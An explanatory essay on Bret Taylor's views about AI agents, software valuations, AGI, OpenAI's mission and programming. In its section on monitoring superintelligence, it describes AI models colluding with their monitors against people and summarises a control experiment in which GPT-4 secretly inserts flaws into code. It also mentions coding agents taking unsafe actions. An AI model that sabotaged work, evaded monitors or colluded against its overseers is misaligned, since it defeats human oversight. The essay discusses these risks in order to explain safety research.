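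Taylor was therefore wrong about the report and could have quoted it in his favour. Its support is modest, because companies may build their own tools precisely when their problem is too unusual for any vendor. Even among the bought tools, a third never reached deployment, far from the nearly perfect record he claims for Sierra. Sierra's best cases are still impressive. Sierra says in its *Year two in review* that one of the largest healthcare companies in the world went live seven weeks after starting.

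### The fall in software shares

Software company valuations fell sharply in early 2026. Collison put the fall at 20% to 30% in about three months and asked Taylor whether it was rational. Taylor said it was, but "a bit overblown".

He explained it by describing how investors value software as a service. They treat a company's subscriptions as an annuity, a yearly payment that shrinks as customers leave. A company that stops hiring can live off that income for a long time. If AI makes customers more likely to leave, the same income today is worth less.

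A simple model shows how sensitive a company's value is to customer losses. In this model, a company will receive $100 million next year, lose a fixed share of its customers each year and win no new ones. If investors want a 10% return, its value is $100 million divided by the sum of 10% and the yearly loss rate. The company is worth $667 million if 5% of customers leave each year and $500 million if 10% leave. If investors raised their estimate of yearly losses from 5% to 10%, its value would therefore fall by 25%, which is the size of fall Collison described.

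Taylor thought the danger was further off than the market assumed, and that investors had marked down the whole sector even though some companies would do well. He recalled that Microsoft once looked like a company of the previous generation. But he also said that software companies will probably be less valuable in ten years than they are now. Investors expect shares to gain value over a decade, so unless those companies pay out a lot of cash in the meantime, his forecast is gloomier than "overblown" suggests.

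### Why ledgers might outlast customer lists

Taylor judges which software companies are safest by looking at their systems of record, the databases that customers treat as the authoritative account of something. Each department tends to have one, so sales teams often use Salesforce and finance teams use SAP or Oracle. Other programs have to connect to these databases, and the vendor can charge for that access, which Taylor compares to collecting taxes. The vendor can also sell the same department more products.

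He thinks agents may change this because they do the work as well as store the information. A list of customers helps a marketing department send emails, but an agent that found many more buyers would be worth more than the list. Collison added that agents can gather data from ten places, so keeping it all in one is now less of an advantage.

A ledger is different because the company needs the record itself. Auditors and tax authorities depend on it, and nobody wants two versions. Taylor's theory is that a product lasts longer the closer it is to a ledger and the less its value depends on people using it to deal with customers. That would put Salesforce, which he once helped run, at greater risk than SAP. The theory also favours companies that sell agents, including Taylor's own.

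But the owners of these databases can defend themselves. In 2025 Salesforce restricted how other companies' AI products could copy and search messages in Slack, its workplace chat service. Agents can do little with records they can't read, so the database owners may be able to charge for agents' access too.

In April 2026, Taylor said people will soon stop clicking through menus, a change that would also threaten software companies. GV's *Sierra*, a post by one of the investors in Taylor's company, quotes him calling this "the end of the era of clicking buttons". Much business software charges for each employee who logs in. If one agent does the work of fifty people filling in forms, the vendor could lose 49 subscriptions even though the customer still needs its database.

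On Cheeky Pint, Taylor imagined software companies publishing instructions for agents and keeping a website for "the rare human who wants to sign in". Collison relayed a different suggestion from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that agents may simply learn to use existing screens. People would click less in either case, but if agents can use existing screens, the old software could stay much as it is.

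Established companies have responded by moving towards agents. Salesforce is buying Fin, and Zendesk, which sells customer service software, is moving from charging per employee to charging for results, as Stanciuc reports. Taylor had said that the incumbents had a "right to win" because of their size and sales teams, but that changing their business model would be hard. Salesforce has found one way to avoid this difficulty by buying a company that has already made the change.

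## What does he say about AGI, OpenAI's mission and the work of programmers?

Taylor, who chairs OpenAI, assumes that models will keep improving, and his views on agents and software depend on that assumption. When Heath asked him to define AGI in September 2025, Taylor said it would match or exceed human intelligence in almost all domains of "digital technology and ideas".

His definition that spring was slightly stricter. According to Farnam Street, he defined AGI as a system that can do any task a person can do at a computer, at least as well. Both definitions leave out the physical world and require the system to be good at things nobody specifically trained it to do.

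### Why clinical trials don't count

Taylor wants to measure intelligence, and he thinks factors other than intelligence limit much of the economy. An AI might invent a drug, but patients still have to take it and doctors have to wait to see its effects. In *The AI Architect*, a February 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he added that removing carbon from the air would take a lot of physical work, however clever the idea behind it.

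Suppose a new drug takes five years of discovery and laboratory work, then seven years of trials and approval. If AI did the first part in a day, the drug would still take seven years. But intelligence can help with trials more than Taylor allows. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI picked better candidates and doubled the success rate to two in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug.

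### Has AGI arrived?

Taylor told Heath that AI had already met the definition of AGI he would have given three years earlier. He was thinking of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Taylor now calls the test "a dumb idea" by a brilliant computer scientist. Changing the definition was reasonable, since a model that could chat still couldn't do most office work, but it means that what he meant by AGI in any forecast depends on when he made it.

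He also told Heath that researchers disagree about whether a model that is very good at mathematics will be good at other things. He expects the skill to carry over if it is a by-product of general training rather than the result of training for a contest such as the Mathematical Olympiad.

By late 2026, AI was far better at mathematics than almost anyone. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was made with AI that November. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which is related to the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

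The results on ordinary paid work are weaker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 41.3% is closer to human level than it looks, because a second, equally skilled freelancer doing the same projects would match or beat the first perhaps half to two-thirds of the time. But the score is an average, so the agent could still fail nearly always in some fields, and Taylor's definition of AGI requires human-level performance in almost all of them. On this evidence, Fable 5.2 is not AGI in his sense, though agents have improved so fast that this may soon change.

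Taylor's account of coding agents helps explain the gap. On Cheeky Pint he said that code suits AI unusually well because everything an agent needs is in one set of text files, and because it can use tests and error messages to detect its mistakes. Software can also check a mathematical proof, but not whether a client will like an animation. AI's skill in mathematics may therefore carry over more slowly to work that is hard to check.

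Some of Taylor's colleagues are closer than he is to saying that AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that in a sense the AGI era had already begun, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, provided for an independent panel to verify any AGI, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

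### His forecast of a breakthrough

Taylor told Heath that he expected "the first true scientific breakthrough to come from an AGI" in the next couple of years, but added that he didn't know. In early 2026 he predicted on Cheeky Pint that AI would make a discovery that year that the general public would notice. He joked that a mathematical proof might not count until he could understand its title.

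If mathematics counts as science, the breakthrough came within his deadline. One of the proofs also matters to physics. In it, OpenAI's system showed that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Outside experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) examined the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They accepted it but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relied on.

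It is harder to say whether the breakthrough came "from an AGI". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had already contributed to major science by predicting the shapes of proteins, work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold could do nothing else, so nobody would call it AGI. The systems behind the 2026 proofs are far more general and would pass the test Taylor had in mind in 2022. They probably fail the one he gave Heath, in which case his forecast is still open. He also hoped for discoveries that improve people's lives, which a proof about prime numbers doesn't do yet.

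### A duty to humanity

When Taylor was considering joining OpenAI's board, he asked his lawyer whether its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, would make him "a fiduciary to humanity", someone legally bound to act in humanity's interest. The lawyer laughed and said it more or less would, Taylor recalled on Masters of Scale.

He also compared the mission to an inkblot test, because people see different things in it. Some worry that people with cheap phones and poor connections won't be able to use AI, and others worry that machines will turn on people, as in *The Terminator*.

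Taylor said on Latent Space that many of the board's discussions are about research and what it means for humanity, mainly in terms of safety but also access. On Cheeky Pint, he said the mission is the board's "sole duty". After the 2023 crisis, he and two other directors rebuilt the board almost from scratch, looking for people who understood nonprofits, safety, the economy and the financing of data centres.

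Taylor told Latent Space that OpenAI is very unlikely to prioritize anything that doesn't serve its mission. But a mission this broad rules out very little. OpenAI has since built an advertising product for ChatGPT, for example. Taylor argues that everyone can benefit from AI only if it is cheap, and advertising can pay for a free service. A critic could reply that advertising also gives OpenAI a reason to keep people chatting for longer than is good for them.

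Taylor made a similar link between money and the mission when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor argued that the company's success would make those shares more valuable and so let the nonprofit give more away. It would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. Taylor had said in his September *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the change would help OpenAI raise capital, and that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission".

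OpenAI's pursuit of profit conflicts with its mission when safety is expensive. If OpenAI held back a lucrative model because it might be dangerous, and the company's value fell by 10%, the nonprofit would lose $13 billion on paper. Taylor said in his *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the nonprofit expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The directors' duty to the mission is supposed to make them accept such a loss, but the restructuring gives them a charitable reason to avoid it.

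Musk's side objected more bluntly to OpenAI's conduct in court, saying "It's not OK to steal a charity." Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that the mission "is larger than the structure", ABC7 News reported. Taylor takes much the same position in his posts.

### Who checks the monitor?

Taylor thinks superintelligence is a useful idea because it raises a safety problem. If a model reasons better than people, people can't supervise it by following its reasoning. "You really have to use technology to monitor the technology," he told Heath. He pointed out that cars and planes already have systems that watch for things that people can't understand or that happen too fast for them.

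Engineers understand those systems, though. A ground-proximity alarm compares a plane's height with the terrain ahead, and its designers can test it thoroughly. An AI that could follow a superintelligence's reasoning would also be hard to understand, so people would need some reason to trust it as a monitor. A second monitor watching the first would have the same problem. The monitor and the superintelligence might share blind spots, as an agent and its supervisor can in Sierra's product, or even work together against the people relying on them. Taylor raised part of this difficulty himself when he asked, but left open, how important it was for a human, and not a "supervisor AI", to understand the system.

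One partial answer is to use an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs while looking for chances to insert hidden flaws, and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to pick out suspicious code for a limited number of human checks. This caught far more sabotage than checking programs at random. But the weaker model is likely to catch less as the gap in ability between the two models grows.

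Proof-checking software offers a stronger guarantee. A small program that people understand well can check each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But this works only when people can state exactly what they want proved, and nobody can define "benefits humanity" that precisely.

OpenAI's leaders do not treat the problem as solved. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman discussed the unsolved problem of sandboxing superhuman models, or confining them to a sealed-off computer environment. A month later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent their systems become and to require safeguards before each increase.

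### Google Maps in a weekend

Taylor still thinks of himself as an engineer first, and the best-known story about him is about programming. By 2005 the browser code for Google Maps had become slow and fragile. It depended on features that Apple's Safari browser lacked, so the team was rebuilding those features by hand. Taylor got frustrated, drank a lot of coffee and rewrote all the code in a weekend, cutting it to about a tenth of its size.

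He told Latent Space that this didn't take genius, because he had written much of the original and knew everything it had to do. He told Heath that an AI agent could probably do the same within a couple of years, and that people would go from being impressed by the story to asking, "Wow people did that?"

Taylor has expressed mixed views on what this means for programmers. He has called AI an "Iron Man suit", which makes the person inside it far more powerful. On Masters of Scale he added that it would probably widen the gap between the best workers and the worst. But *OpenAI's chairman says ChatGPT is 'obviating' his own job* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that when he used the phrase again in August 2025, he also said that AI was "obviating" the thing he identifies with.

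His other comparison is with *Hidden Figures*, a film about the women who did calculations by hand for the American space programme. Their job title was "computer". When an IBM machine arrives, one of them teaches herself to program it, partly to protect her job. Her old occupation disappears, but she has a new one because she learned to program early.

Taylor says young people should still study computer science, "but honestly no one really knows". He thinks a programmer's job has always been deciding what to build and making sure it works, not typing, and he expects people to keep doing that job as operators of "code-generating machines".

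### Languages for machines to write

Taylor argues that if machines write the code, people should stop using languages designed to be easy to write. Python is popular because people can write it quickly, but its programs run slowly, and many mistakes appear only when a program is in use. Rust is harder to write, but that matters less when an AI does the work. Its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects whole classes of errors, such as using a piece of memory after giving it up, which hackers often exploit. People can therefore check ordinary Rust code for these errors by compiling it instead of reading it.

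He would like to go further and use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers reserve this for things like security protocols because it is so tedious. Taylor argues that if AI does the tedious part, even a trivial phone app could come with a proof. Otherwise people must either read every line, which slows the work to human speed, or trust code that nobody has checked.

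One of his hosts objected that somebody still has to say precisely what the program should do. Taylor agreed, and added that a product plan might describe what a button does but not what happens if someone presses it when the internet is down. He guessed that about 95% of a traditional product's behaviour is decided in the code and never written down elsewhere. A proof can't show that the AI chose well in cases nobody thought to specify.

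This makes his more recent view harder to accept. In early 2026 he said on Cheeky Pint that he was trying to force himself not to care about code, just as he doesn't care about the machine instructions a compiler produces. He suggested that a written record of what the customer needed might outlast the code, which engineers could throw away and regenerate. But a compiler follows fixed rules and preserves the program's meaning, whereas an AI agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses. If the code holds 95% of the decisions, a company that kept only the written record would lose most of them. It would need to keep a thorough set of tests too.

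### What coding agents have done since

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about eight months of full-time work just to read that much code. The project was far larger than what Taylor did in his weekend, and it is close to what Taylor had called for on Latent Space, where he wanted AI to rewrite old C code in Rust.

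The Bun port is less typical than it sounds, for two reasons. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner was testing his employer's product. A port also starts with an unusually complete specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and Taylor had the same advantage with Google Maps.

Taylor predicted in early 2026 that most Silicon Valley companies would stop writing code by hand that year. Engineers at OpenAI say they wrote none of the code for a new advertising product by hand. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that they built it in six weeks with coding agents, using several layers of tests and reviewing changes in batches. The agents sometimes wrote sloppy code or took unsafe actions. Brian Yang, who presented the project, described engineers as managers of agents, much as Taylor had.

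Controlled studies have found smaller gains. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported that AI made the programmers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were too uncertain to rule out no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers now avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Agents have improved greatly since then, but the first study is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates.

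Beginners have the most reason to worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell almost 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held up or grew. AI probably doesn't explain all of the fall, which began before coding agents were much use, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic.

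Taylor expects the most valuable people to be what he calls hyper-generalists, who understand the customer, the design and the engineering, and can use agents to build a product almost alone. Engineers have usually acquired the judgement this requires by spending years doing small tasks for more experienced colleagues. Companies can now give those tasks to an agent more easily than any others, and a computer science degree doesn't replace the experience of doing them.
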